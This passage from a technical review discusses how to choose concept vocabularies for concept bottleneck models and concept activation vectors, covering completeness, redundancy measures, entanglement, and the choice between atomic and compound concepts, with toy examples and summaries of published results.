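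The study covered only ten classes, such as aeroplanes and zebras, which are much easier to tell apart than 200 bird species. The exact split also works only at layers followed only by linear operations. Still, the method can find evidence that a list of expected features would miss, such as the human hand that was one of its concepts for the tailed frog.

### Why a larger set can be worse

Given enough data, adding a concept never lowers completeness, because g can ignore it. With limited data, each extra concept adds another weight to estimate and makes the head more likely to fit chance patterns in the training images. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar try to capture this trade-off in a theorem in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (2024).

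They consider a head that works on an embedding such as CLIP's, a list of d numbers for each image, and assume that

- each concept is a direction in the embedding space;
- the correct output is an exact linear function of the embedding, with no noise;
- the images are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction;
- the head learns by least squares from n examples.

The misspecification, ε, is the squared length of the part of the correct weight vector that lies outside the space spanned by the concepts. It is 0 when some weighted sum of the concept scores gives the correct output. For k concepts, the theorem gives the expected squared error of the concept-based model as

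R_C = [1 − n(d − k) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] · R_b + n · [1/d + (d − n) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] · ε,

where R_b is the error of a head trained on the whole embedding. The first term grows with the number of concepts. The second grows with what they leave out, and it matters more as the number of examples rises.

The direction of this trade-off is more reliable than the exact formula, because one step of the proof rearranges the generalised inverse of a matrix product in a way that isn't always valid. For example, if ε is 0 and there are at least as many examples as concepts, least squares recovers the correct output exactly, so the error should be 0. But the theorem gives a positive error when there are fewer examples than embedding dimensions.

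A textbook result for normally distributed inputs leads to the same practical conclusion. When n is greater than k + 1, the expected error is ε(n − 1)/(n − k − 1). Suppose that 10 concepts leave a misspecification ε of 0.2 and that 50 concepts reduce it to 0.1. With 60 examples, the small set has an error of 0.24 and the large one 0.66. With 1,000 examples, the large set does better, with an error of 0.11 compared with 0.20 for the small one.

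Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. They trained linear heads on CLIP scores for concepts from GPT-4, using 40 to 10,000 training images and ten random repetitions. Smaller concept sets did better with few images, and larger sets did better with many. This experiment supports the trade-off more strongly than the theorem does, because real image embeddings are hardly isotropic and class labels are not exact linear functions of them.

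A concept should therefore be included only if it reduces ε, and the required reduction should be larger when there are few labelled images. The paper recommends dropping any concept that the others already span. But an exact copy such as "red chest" is harmless to a least-squares fit when examples outnumber concepts, because it adds no new direction. Near-copies are harmful because the head can use the small differences between them to fit noise.

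### A good average can hide a badly represented class

Completeness is an average over images, so it can be high on a dataset with many classes even when the vocabulary fails completely on one of them. If each of n equally frequent classes has one fixed row of concept answers, and there are k distinct rows, then completeness relative to a perfect classifier is (k − 1)/(n − 1). For example, if two of 200 bird species share a row and the others each have their own, the vocabulary can't separate those two, but its completeness is 198/199, or about 0.995.

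Yeh and colleagues also define completeness for each class, counting accuracy only on that class's images. This helps locate failures but can assign them to the wrong class. With "red breast" as the only concept, g might answer A for every red-breasted bird and C for the others. A and C would then have a completeness of 1, while B and D would have −0.33 because g's accuracy on them is below chance. Yet the vocabulary represents A no better than B. A table of which classes g confuses with each other would show that the vocabulary fails to separate A from B.

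*ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for a separate small set of concepts for each class. Its model is a CBM that also learns which concepts tend to occur together, which imply others, and which exclude each other. To test a set, the method keeps the scores of its concepts, marks all other concepts as unknown, and has the model infer them from these relations. The set is sufficient if the model then predicts both the concepts and the classes at least as well as it did with all of its own concept scores. This is stricter than completeness because the model must predict the concepts as well as the class. In the toy example, the set of c1 and c3 would pass because "red chest" follows from "red breast", c4 follows from c1 and c3 together, and "has wings" is always true.

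On CUB, a single set of concepts shared by all classes kept 101% of the full model's accuracy, but the search for class-specific sets succeeded for only 166 of the 200 species. Those sets averaged 8.4 of the 112 concepts and had an average balanced accuracy of 97.4%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of the species' own images that the model accepts and the share of other images that it rejects. The 97.4% average excludes the other 34 species. If their balanced accuracy were 50%, the chance level, the average over all 200 would be about 89%.

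The search can fail even when the vocabulary represents a species well, because it adds concepts greedily and can miss a set that works. It also used little data, since Sui and colleagues had 1,198 validation images for the 200 species, or about six per species. Still, the 34 species for which the search failed are sensible ones to inspect first.

Some of the successful sets are also suspiciously small. The set for the Western Gull contains only "white crown", the one for the California Gull only "white forehead", and the one for the Northern Fulmar only a hooked seabird bill, while the Scissor-tailed Flycatcher needs 28 concepts. During testing, every concept outside the set is unknown, so the Western Gull's set can only separate birds with white crowns from birds without them. If ten other species had white crowns, accepting every white-crowned bird as a Western Gull would reject 189 of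 the 199 other species, and the balanced accuracy would be about 97.5%. But if all species were equally common, only one in eleven of the accepted birds would be a Western Gull, so a set can score very well in this test without identifying its class.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Sui and colleagues used the true labels for the selected concepts when they tested the class-specific sets. In practice, a model has to detect each concept in the image, and it may do this less reliably than it recognises the class. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how often this happens. They trained a linear classifier to detect each concept in Broden and CUB, using the activations of an ImageNet-trained network as input. They then compared these detectors with classifiers for the scene and bird classes that such concepts are used to explain.

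The researchers used average precision, which is high when the images that show a concept rank near the top by the detector's score. This measure favours common concepts, so they used a normalised version that treats every concept and class as equally rare. The median was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. On CUB, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

Even the most important concepts in an explanation can be harder to learn than the class being explained. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked the five most important concepts in published-style explanations of ten randomly chosen scenes, and every scene had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). For "water park", three of the five were easier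 than the class.

Such results cast doubt on an explanation because the explanation suggests that the model first recognises a toilet and then concludes that the room is a bathroom. Suppose a model always detects "red breast" correctly but detects "hooked beak" correctly only 80% of the time. If it relied on these two concepts alone, it could identify at most 80% of the toy birds. If its actual accuracy is 95%, it must be using something else that the two concepts merely accompany. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

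A concept that is harder to recognise than the class isn't necessarily a false explanation, because several weak clues can add up to a strong one. If five independent clues each point to the right answer 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. A class can therefore be easier to recognise than any of the concepts a model uses for it. The clues in real images aren't independent, so the gain is usually smaller.

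The comparison may also have put the concepts at a disadvantage. The scene classifier had learned its classes from a large dataset made for that purpose, whereas the concept detectors were linear classifiers on top of a network trained for a different task. A concept might be present in a network's activations in a form that a linear classifier can't detect. Ramaswamy and colleagues repeated the test with a network trained on scenes and found no significant difference, which weakens the objection about the choice of network but not the one about linear detectors.

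The low percentages also partly reflect the normalisation. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the images with a concept and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the concept occurs in one image in ten, 91% of the flagged images show it. If it occurs in one image in 365, the rate assumed for Broden, only 20% do. Treating concepts and classes alike makes the comparison fair, but the normalised score understates how usable a common concept such as "window" is in practice.

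Going by the medians, applying the rule strictly would delete at least half of the CUB attributes, and with them the distinctions between many species. A milder approach is to measure completeness with the model's concept scores instead of the true concept labels. In the toy example, "red breast" and "hooked beak" have a completeness of 1 with true labels but only 0.73 if the beak detector is right 80% of the time. The gap shows how much of the problem comes from detection, which a better detector could fix without changing the vocabulary.

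## Measuring overlap and dependence between concepts

Adding "red chest" to a vocabulary that already contains "red breast" leaves completeness unchanged, so an analyst has to compare the concepts with one another to find repetition. Two concepts can be related in at least five ways.

| Relation | Example | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "red breast" and "red chest" | Cosine similarity of the phrases' text vectors |
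| Same images | "has a beak" and "has feathers" in photographs of birds and cats | Mutual information, or intersection over union |
| Implication | "beagle" and "dog" | Share of images with the first concept that also show the second |
| Causal or habitual co-occurrence | "has wings" and "flies" | How often the concepts occur together, compared with chance |
| Entanglement | "red" and "triangle" in a network that has seen red only on triangles | Cosine similarity of the two CAVs |

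Whether two concepts mean the same thing depends only on the words, so it doesn't change between datasets, but whether they mark the same images can. Implication runs in one direction, since every beagle is a dog but most dogs aren't beagles. It follows from the meanings, so no correctly labelled image can be an exception. Co-occurrence has exceptions, even when one concept helps to cause the other. Wings help to cause flight, for example, but penguins have wings and don't fly. Entanglement is a property of a particular trained network, and it can affect concepts that are unrelated in meaning.

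Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images with both concepts divided by the number with at least one. Mutual information uses the formula given earlier for a concept and a class, with a second concept in place of the class. In the toy example, "red breast" (c1) and "red chest" (c2) are both present in half the images and both absent in the other half. Each half contributes ½ · log₂(½ / ¼) = ½, so I(c1; c2) = 1 bit. "Red breast" and "hooked beak" (c3) show all four combinations equally often, exactly as independent concepts would, so I(c1; c3) = 0. For "red breast" and "red breast with hooked beak" (c4), three combinations occur:

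I(c1; c4) = ¼ · log₂(¼ / ⅛) + ¼ · log₂(¼ / ⅜) + ½ · log₂(½ / ⅜) = 0.2500 − 0.1462 + 0.2075 = 0.311 bits.

| Pair | Mutual information | IoU | Share of the first concept's images that show the second | Share of the second concept's images that show the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1, c2 "red chest" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c1, c3 "hooked beak" | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c1, c4 "red breast with hooked beak" | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
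| c1, c5 "has wings" | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

### Where the measures disagree

IoU gives "red breast" the same overlap with "has wings" as with c4, although having wings gives no information about a bird's breast. The shares in the table can also mislead, because a high share is evidence of implication only when it exceeds the share in the whole collection. All birds with c4 have a red breast, compared with half of the whole collection, so c4 raises the share from 0.5 to 1. The share of red-breasted birds that have wings is also 1, but this is not evidence of implication because every bird in the collection has wings.

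Mutual information and IoU also give different results for opposite concepts. Suppose half the birds have a long bill and the rest a short one. "Long bill" and "short bill" then have a mutual information of 1 bit, the same as exact duplicates, but an IoU of 0 because no bird has both. A classifier needs only one of the two concepts, since each determines the other, but a reader would hardly consider them the same feature.

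The maximum mutual information also depends on how common the concepts are. Two identical concepts present in 1% of the images have a mutual information of only 0.081 bits, so a cut-off of 0.3 bits would keep both and flag c1 and c4 instead. Dividing by the entropy of the rarer concept (the most mutual information it can have with another concept) gives exact duplicates a score of 1, while c1 and c4 score 0.311/0.811, or 0.38. The normalised score still depends on the collection. "Has a beak" and "has feathers" have a mutual information of 1 bit in a collection that is half birds and half cats, but 0 in a collection of birds alone, because every image has both.

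Comparing concepts in pairs can also understate repetition. "Red breast" and "hooked beak" each share 0.311 bits with c4, but together they determine c4 and so supply all 0.811 bits of its information.

Sui and colleagues measure several relations from the same counts. For each pair of concepts i and j, their method compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if the concepts were independent:

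ρ = (expected frequency − observed frequency) / expected frequency,

with negative values set to 0. Let ρ₁₀ be the value for images with i but not j, ρ₀₁ the value for images with j but not i, and ρ₁₁ the value for images with both. Co-occurrence is then √(ρ₁₀ · ρ₀₁), the implication from i to j is ρ₁₀ − ρ₀₁ (or 0 if that is negative), and exclusion is ρ₁₁. In a large collection with the toy proportions, c1 and c2 get a co-occurrence of 1 and no implication. The implication from c4 to c1 is 1 − ⅓ = 0.67, and nothing points the other way. "Has wings" gets 0 for everything, as it should. The full method replaces the observed frequency with the upper end of a confidence interval and discounts combinations for which it expects few examples. Training then adjusts the values further.

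Frequencies don't show whether a relation between two concepts is necessary or only common, so someone has to read the pairs to tell. On CUB, the strongest implication the model learned was from a yellow forehead to a bill shorter than the head, at 0.919, but a bird with a yellow forehead could by definition have a long bill. One of the strongest exclusions, at 0.994, was between two bill lengths, which can't both be true of the same bird.

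### How related concepts distort explanations and corrections

When concepts are duplicates, a linear head can divide the weight among them in any way without changing its predictions. The penalty used in training often determines the split. If the weights of "red breast" and "red chest" must add up to 2, a penalty on squared weights is lowest when each is 1. A penalty on absolute weights is the same for 2 and 0 as for 1 and 1, so the split depends on incidental details of training. If the vocabulary has four wordings of the feature, the squared penalty gives each a weight of 0.5. All four then rank below a "hooked beak" with a weight of 1, although their combined weight is twice as large.

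Concepts that are only similar cause a milder form of this problem. In a least-squares fit with two concepts, a correlation of r between their scores multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.95, the variance is about ten times as large as for uncorrelated concepts, so retraining on a slightly different sample can change the order of the concepts in the explanation.

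When one concept implies another, the weight of one depends on whether the other is in the vocabulary. Suppose a head computes c1 + c3 + 0.5 · c4. Bird A then scores 2.5, but "red breast with hooked beak" (c4) contributes only 0.5, since its weight covers just what the combination adds to its parts. If c1 and c3 are removed and the head is refitted to the same four scores by least squares, the weight of c4 rises to 1.83 because it now includes most of the effect of the other two concepts. Both weights are correct for their vocabularies, but readers who each see only one of them could draw quite different conclusions about the combination.

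A person who corrects one score may also leave the others contradicting it. Bird C has a hooked beak but no red breast. Suppose a model gives it a 1 for all five concepts, and the user changes "red breast" to 0 but leaves "red breast with hooked beak" at 1. No bird can match both scores. Five yes-or-no concepts have 32 combinations, and the four toy birds show only four of them, so the training data contain no examples of how the head should respond to the other 28.

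### Entangled concept vectors

Entanglement can mislead even when the vocabulary contains no duplicates and every image is correctly labelled. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied it in CAVs. An analyst names a CAV after the images that define it, but the direction may represent more than its name suggests. A vector called "striped" might also respond to red. By their definition, the CAV v₁ for one concept is entangled with a second concept if

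a⁺ · v₁ > a⁻ · v₁

for every image that shows the second concept, with internal numbers a⁺, and every image that doesn't, with internal numbers a⁻. In other words, the vector for "striped" would rank every red image above every image without red.

This condition is very strict because a single exception breaks it. The linear classifiers behind CAVs are typically 80% to 95% accurate, so many CAVs would fail the same test for their own concept. In their main experiments, Nicolson and colleagues therefore treated entanglement as a matter of degree. They trained several CAVs for each concept, using different random images as the negative examples, and measured the average cosine similarity between CAVs.

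They built a synthetic dataset called Elements so that they would know which concepts a model needed. Each image has four objects, and each object has a colour, a shape and a texture. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles". The researchers trained networks on three versions of the dataset:

- In E1, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely.
- In E2, only triangles could be red, though triangles could also have other colours.
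- In E3, red and triangle always occurred together.

The cosine between the "red" and "triangle" CAVs showed no positive association in E1 and a small one in E2. In E3 it was close to the cosine between two CAVs for the same concept. CAVs for mutually exclusive colours had negative cosines, so the vector for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green". This effect was weaker with six colours than with three. This may be because the cosine between any two of k directions spread as far apart as possible is −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. Concepts in natural images seldom exclude one another so cleanly, and Nicolson and colleagues doubt that the same pattern would appear there.

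Nicolson and colleagues then measured which concepts mattered to the class "striped triangles", using Kim and colleagues' score, which is the share of a class's images for which a small step along the CAV raises the class score. In E1, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high across several layers. In E2, "red" did too, although colour has no part in the definition of the class. Of the 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained striped triangles, and the E2 network recognised them in every one. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably didn't use red. This is plausible but not certain, because every red object in E2 is a triangle and a network could therefore give red a little weight without making a mistake.

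Even a slight entanglement can produce a high score. Suppose the class score rises only in the triangle direction, (1, 0), and the CAV for "red" is (0.05, 0.999). Moving towards "red" then raises the class score at a rate of 0.05 for every image. Kim and colleagues' score is the fraction of images with a positive effect, however small, so "red" gets the maximum of 1. Comparing this score with those for random vectors would not expose the problem, because the small tilt towards "triangle" is systematic.

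In a network trained on ImageNet, the CAVs closest to "field" were "grass" and "earth", and those closest to "sidewalk" were "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the pictures that defined "hedge" showed a path or road beside the hedge. An association between CAVs may therefore come from the images the analyst chose, even if the network can represent the two concepts separately.

Nicolson and colleagues also trained a network to recognise melanoma and built CAVs for 12 clinical concepts and three possible distractions, such as a ruler in the photograph. With random images as negative examples, the linear classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate, where 50% is chance. Using images labelled as lacking the concept instead raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%, but the vectors for opposite concepts were then often the most similar to each other. For example, "regular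 vascular structures" had a cosine of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and zero or negative cosines with every other concept.

Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this happened because the opposites shared the same negative images. If those images show no blood vessels, both vectors may mostly represent whether vessels are visible, rather than whether they are regular or irregular. The researchers concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could give meaningful scores, even though the scores agreed across layers and irregular features counted towards malignancy, as a dermatologist would expect. Plausible scores are therefore weak evidence that the vectors match their names.

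The paper recommends several checks that can reveal a bad vector but don't repair it. For entanglement, it advises checking that related concepts are as similar as one would expect, and remembering that a positive score may be due to an associated concept. It also recommends making CAVs at several layers. In Elements, "cross" appeared to count for a class at one layer and against it at the next. About 23% of the concept–class pairs tested in Elements and 14% of those in ImageNet showed substantial disagreement between layers. Finally, the paper recommends mapping which regions of the image contribute to a vector, because a CAV trained on stripes at the left may represent only stripes in that position.

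### Separating the vectors

One possible fix is to make the vectors orthogonal (at right angles to one another). In the example above, subtracting the triangle part from the CAV for "red" leaves (0, 0.999). A step in this direction no longer changes the class score. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) orthogonalises concept vectors in a network that has already been trained, using images with a yes-or-no label for every concept. Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed in 2020, works during training instead. According to *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023), it adds a layer that keeps the concept vectors orthogonal. The 2023 paper's method searches for independent directions in an existing network, without an extra layer or a list of concepts.

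Orthogonality suits concepts like "red" and "triangle", which have separate meanings but happened to occur together in the training images. It works badly for duplicates. If the vectors for "red breast" and "red chest" have a cosine of 0.99, removing the first from the second leaves a remainder with 14% of the original length, which is probably mostly noise. When one concept implies another, the original name no longer describes the vector. A "beagle" vector with its "dog" component removed means something like "beagle rather than another breed", so the analyst would have to relabel it.

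Right angles between vectors also don't guarantee independent scores. If two internal numbers have a correlation of 0.6 across the images, the scores of concepts that lie along those two axes also have a correlation of 0.6, even though the cosine between the concept vectors is 0. Whitening deals with this by making the internal numbers uncorrelated, but subtracting one CAV from another doesn't solve the problem.

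In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) look for mixing inside a CBM. They sort the filters of one layer, units that each respond to some visual pattern, into 16 groups, so that filters in the same group tend to be active on the same images. They also correlate each filter with every concept. Group coherence is high when the filters in a group are mostly tied to the same concept. Concept coverage is the share of a concept's relevant filters that lie in its main group. The integrity score is the square root of the product of the two, so a high value on one can't make up for a low value on the other.

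An extra training term then rewards filters for resembling others in their group more than those outside it. On CUB, this raised the integrity score from 0.50 to 0.62 and bird accuracy from 65.3% to 68.7%, while concept accuracy stayed at about 91%. On datasets of faces and animals, integrity rose by only 0.06 and 0.03. These figures all come from a single training run, and the extra term rewards much the same grouping that the score measures. The score also detects duplicates poorly, because two concepts with identical labels correlate identically with every filter, so a group that serves both still counts as coherent.

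### Removing concepts that overlap

One can also shorten the vocabulary instead of changing the network. The general list of 15,000 phrases used with GRACE, the method in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, gives an idea of how much there may be to remove. One of the 120 clusters of related phrases mentioned earlier contains "staring", "gazing" and "observing", and another contains "kitchen", "small kitchen" and "kitchen pantry".

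The researchers regard a median of 16 clusters among a class's 25 most active concepts as relatively low redundancy. Random picks from 120 clusters of equal size would cover about 23, but the concepts for one class ought to be related, so some clustering is desirable. The drop to 9 without the calibration module is more informative. The module, a small network that multiplies each concept's match with the image by a number between 0 and 1, evidently spreads the explanation over more subjects. However, the clusters reflect only similarity of meaning, so the count doesn't measure overlap between concepts that differ in meaning but mark the same images.

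The same paper tested removal directly on a vocabulary of 2,139 concepts for videos. The procedure repeatedly picks the concept whose text vector is least like any weighted sum of those already chosen, so it can detect a phrase that several others jointly cover, which a comparison of pairs cannot. The researchers compared the resulting descriptions with people's judgments of how similar two videos were. The rank correlation was 0.563 with the full list, 0.514 with 343 concepts and 0.421 with 79. Removing 84% of the concepts thus lowered the correlation by a modest 0.05 or so. A list of 414 concepts requested from the language model GPT-5.4 reached 0.523, so pruning a long list may have little advantage over asking for a shorter one.

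Removing an overlapping concept leaves fewer concepts among which an explanation can split the credit for a prediction. It also leaves fewer related scores that could be inconsistent with a corrected one. However, it loses any distinction that only the deleted concept expressed. Decorrelating the concepts keeps them all but doesn't necessarily make their scores trustworthy. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, cite 2021 experiments in which scores still leaked information about the class after the researchers had explicitly decorrelated the concepts.

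### Keeping the concepts and modelling their dependence

Other researchers regard the dependence as knowledge worth keeping. Nicolson and colleagues themselves say that the sky is often blue and that a model shouldn't treat "sky" and "blue" as independent. An ordinary CBM doesn't use this knowledge when someone corrects one of its concept scores. The scores may be correlated, since they come from the same image, but changing one doesn't change the others. Sinha and Zhang list the assumption that concepts are independent among the five main limitations of CBMs trained with concept labels.

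Stochastic CBMs, introduced by Vandenhirtz and colleagues in 2024, predict both the individual concept scores and how they vary together, so correcting one score can also shift related ones. For two normally distributed scores with equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, if one turns out to be 1 higher than expected, the expected value of the other rises by 0.8. This helps prevent contradictions, but correlation is symmetric, so it cannot by itself express that "beagle" implies "dog" but "dog" does not imply "beagle".

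The causally reliable CBMs of 2025 arrange the concepts in a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, using data and background knowledge to find the arrows. The direction matters when predicting the effect of a change. Suppose that 60 of 100 animals have wings, 54 of those fly, and no others do. Of the 46 animals that don't fly, 6 have wings, so learning that an animal can't fly lowers the probability that it has wings from 60% to 13%. Preventing an animal from flying, however, would not remove its wings. A user who corrects "flies" to "doesn't fly" is usually reporting a fact about the picture, so the model can use the correlation to update "wings", provided it also takes account of any wings it can see. A claim such as "the score would be lower if this bird could not fly" requires the causal graph. Such claims are reliable only if the arrows are correct, and photographs alone often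 can't determine which way an arrow should point.

ReCBM, the 2026 model from Sui and colleagues, uses the co-occurrences, implications and exclusions described above to revise doubtful concept scores. It estimates how uncertain each concept is. Uncertain concepts have less influence on the others and are corrected more by them, while confident scores with little related evidence stay close to their original values. Sui and colleagues tested the model by corrupting a growing share of the concept scores, either replacing them with 0.5 ("missing") or reversing the yes-or-no answer. The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over all levels of corruption and three datasets.

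| Model | Concepts, missing scores | Classes, missing scores | Concepts, reversed scores | Classes, reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM (concepts and head trained separately) | 64.5 | 66.5 | 50.1 | 28.7 |
| Stochastic CBM | 61.1 | 38.5 | 56.4 | 36.1 |
| ReCBM | 86.6 | 73.7 | 76.0 | 57.6 |

The test favours ReCBM because it marked every corrupted score as unreliable. ReCBM was trained on scores corrupted and marked in much the same way, whereas an ordinary CBM has no input for such a mark. In real use, a model is often confidently wrong. The test is still relevant to practice, because a person may notice that a score is doubtful without knowing the right answer. When Sui and colleagues reversed half the scores and then marked more and more of them as unreliable, without supplying the correct values, both concept and class accuracy rose.

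In their ablations on CUB with half the scores missing, removing the relations lowered concept accuracy from 91.5% to 58.0%, but bird accuracy only from 67.3% to 66.2%. With half the scores reversed, removing the relations lowered concept accuracy from 87.7% to 50.0% and bird accuracy from 40.1% to 0.1%. The relations did harm when the researchers kept them but switched off the control by uncertainty. Bird accuracy with missing scores then dropped to 16.6%, far below the 66.2% of the model with no relations, presumably because each bad score now affected its neighbours.

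Modelling dependence doesn't solve the problem of duplicates. ReCBM can adjust the scores for "red chest" and "red breast" together, but its head still receives both, and the split of credit between them remains arbitrary. It is better to delete one. "Beagle" and "dog" are both worth keeping if the task needs both levels, because every beagle is a dog and a model can safely enforce that rule. A correlation with exceptions, such as the one between yellow foreheads and short bills, needs more caution. If a bird has a yellow forehead and a long bill, and the model is unsure about the bill, the learned relation will push the score towards the wrong answer.

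## Choosing between atomic and compound concepts

A compound concept combines some of the other concepts in use, whereas an atomic concept does not. The toy concept "red breast with hooked beak" (c4) is compound, and it overlaps with "red breast" (c1) and "hooked beak" (c3) because any bird that has c4 also has both of them. A rule against overlap would count against c4, but a classifier sometimes needs such a concept.

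The distinction therefore depends on the vocabulary and its purpose. "Beak" is atomic for a birdwatcher but compound for an anatomist, who has separate words for the upper and lower jaw and the horny sheath over them. "Hooked beak" is atomic in the toy vocabulary, but would become a compound if an analyst added "hooked" and "beak". Conversely, c4 would become atomic if the analyst deleted c1 and c3.

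### When the parts do not determine the compound

Lee and colleagues note that "fluffy" and "ear" together do not necessarily imply "fluffy ear". A photograph of a smooth-eared cat on a fluffy rug contains both concepts but not the compound. If a model scores concepts for the image as a whole, this photograph and one of a fluffy-eared cat both get a 1 for "fluffy" and a 1 for "ear", so no head, however complicated, can separate them using those two scores alone. The compound adds the missing information by linking the attribute to the part.

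Each toy picture, by contrast, shows one bird with one breast and one beak, so c4 is present exactly when c1 and c3 both are. Its score is the product of their scores, so a head that can multiply doesn't need c4.

Atomic concepts require a smaller vocabulary. Ten colours and fifteen body parts need 25 words, while every colour of every part needs 150 phrases. The same word can also describe many classes, so a reader who has learned what "red" refers to in the model can apply it to both robins and fire engines. Atomic concepts are also easier to check because they occur more often. If each of two independent features appears in 50 of 1,000 photographs, only two or three will show both, which is too few to test a detector for the combination.

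A vocabulary of very small units loses information about which property belongs to which part. CUB's separate colour labels for each body part are repetitive, but they let a classifier distinguish a red breast from a red crown.

### A class that needs the overlapping concept

Suppose the task is to separate birds A and D from birds B and C. A has both a red breast and a hooked beak, D has neither, and B and C have one each. A linear head with only c1 and c3 computes

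score = w₀ + w₁ · c1 + w₃ · c3.

The scores of A and D add up to 2w₀ + w₁ + w₃, and so do the scores of B and C. To separate the groups, the head would have to put A and D above some threshold t and B and C below it. The first sum would then be greater than 2t and the second less than 2t, which is impossible because the two sums are equal. This is the odd-or-even problem from the discussion of completeness, where a linear classifier could get at most three of the four combinations right.

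"Red chest" can't help because it repeats c1, and "has wings" only adds the same constant to every score. With c4, however, the head can compute 1 − c1 − c3 + 2 · c4:

| Bird | c1 | c3 | c4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three concepts are necessary. Without c3, birds C and D have the same scores, and without c1, birds B and D do. The smallest vocabulary that works with a linear head therefore contains the compound c4 and both of its parts, although c4 shares 0.311 bits with each part.

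The example is contrived, and a linear head can name the four birds individually from c1 and c3 alone. A compound of this kind is needed when one concept reverses the effect of another. Here a hooked beak is evidence for the group {A, D} if the breast is red and against it otherwise.

### Leaving the combining to the head

An alternative is to keep only c1 and c3 and let the head combine them. A decision tree that splits on the breast and then on the beak would classify all four birds correctly. Computing the compound from its parts also prevents the contradictory corrections described earlier, because the product c1 · c3 becomes 0 when someone changes either part to 0.

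The drawback is that a single weight no longer describes a concept's effect. "Hooked beak" is evidence for {A, D} in one branch of the tree and against it in the other, so any explanation has to include the branch. The 112 concepts of the original bird CBM form 6,216 possible pairs and 227,920 possible triples. A head that can use all of them is hard to inspect, even if most have small weights.

Decision trees can also be harder to read than they look. Wang and Paschke describe a 2024 model by Rodríguez and colleagues that replaces the linear head with a soft decision tree, in which every branch has a probability. Each node receives the full list of concepts and every leaf contributes to the prediction, so a reader has no single short path to follow.

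### A library of single words

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Multimodal Deep Neural Networks*, tried to build a vocabulary from atomic concepts alone. Their Concept Selection Model starts from a library meant to be comprehensive, covering the concepts people commonly use, and atomic, with each entry a smallest unit of meaning. They object to phrases such as "small, black insect with six legs" because people write them with a particular class in mind.

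The library comes from Visual Genome, a collection of about 100,000 images with descriptions. A scene graph breaks each description into objects, attributes and relations. For example, the sentence "Park bench is made of grey weathered wood" yields separate entries for the bench, its colour and its condition. Keeping the nouns and adjectives gave 13,933 concepts.

The method selects words in two stages. In the first, CLIP scores every word on every training image, and the method picks the word whose scores vary most. It then removes that word's direction from the image vectors, so that "puppy" has little variance left after "dog" is picked, and repeats until it has 1,000 words. This stage doesn't use the class labels. The second stage multiplies each word's scores by a weight between 0 and 1 and trains these weights together with a linear head. The method keeps the words with the highest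 weights, two per class in the main experiments, and trains a new head on those words alone.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is the average over seven datasets.

| Input to the linear head | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Hairstyles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words from the library | 72.1 | 83.2 | 24.8 | 71.9 |
| Words from ConceptNet | 87.0 | 84.2 | 12.7 | 78.0 |
| Words chosen by the model | 97.1 | 85.1 | 40.8 | 84.3 |
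| CLIP's image vector, no concepts | 98.1 | 87.0 | 51.8 | 87.2 |

The selection clearly works when the vocabulary is small. It adds 25 points over random words on CIFAR-10, with 20 words, but only about 2 points on CIFAR-100, with 200 words.

A study with 20 participants tested whether the words matched the images. Participants picked the most prominent of four words for a photograph and agreed with the model 69.5% of the time, compared with 29.5% for a random vocabulary. Without the first selection stage, agreement was 51.5%. Participants also saw the four main concepts behind a wrong prediction and chose one to set to zero. This corrected the prediction in 33% of cases, compared with 8% for the random vocabulary.

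These results don't show that atomic concepts are better than compound ones, because Shang and colleagues did not run the same selection on a library of phrases. Some of the chosen words are themselves compound, such as "fishing boat", "shepherd dog" and "American bison", each of which is a single node in a scene graph. Two of the five most variable concepts for CIFAR-10, "frog" and "airplane", are class names, so part of the accuracy comes from concepts that explain nothing.

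The first stage may even favour compounds. Suppose "fishing" and "boat" have directions at right angles, and their scores have equal variance and a correlation of r. If the direction for "fishing boat" lies halfway between them, its scores have 1 + r times the variance of either part, so the method will pick the compound before either part whenever the parts tend to occur together.

### Adding concept vectors

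Atomic vocabularies would be more powerful if a model could derive the compounds. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, studied whether this is possible by adding vectors. They call concept vectors compositional if the vector for a combination is a weighted sum of the vectors for its parts:

R(cᵢ with cⱼ) = wᵢ · R(cᵢ) + wⱼ · R(cⱼ), with positive weights.

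Each image showed a single object in one of three colours and one of three shapes. The reference vector for each concept was the average of CLIP's vectors for all the images that show it. The vectors for colours were roughly at right angles to those for shapes, but the vectors for different colours were not at right angles to each other.

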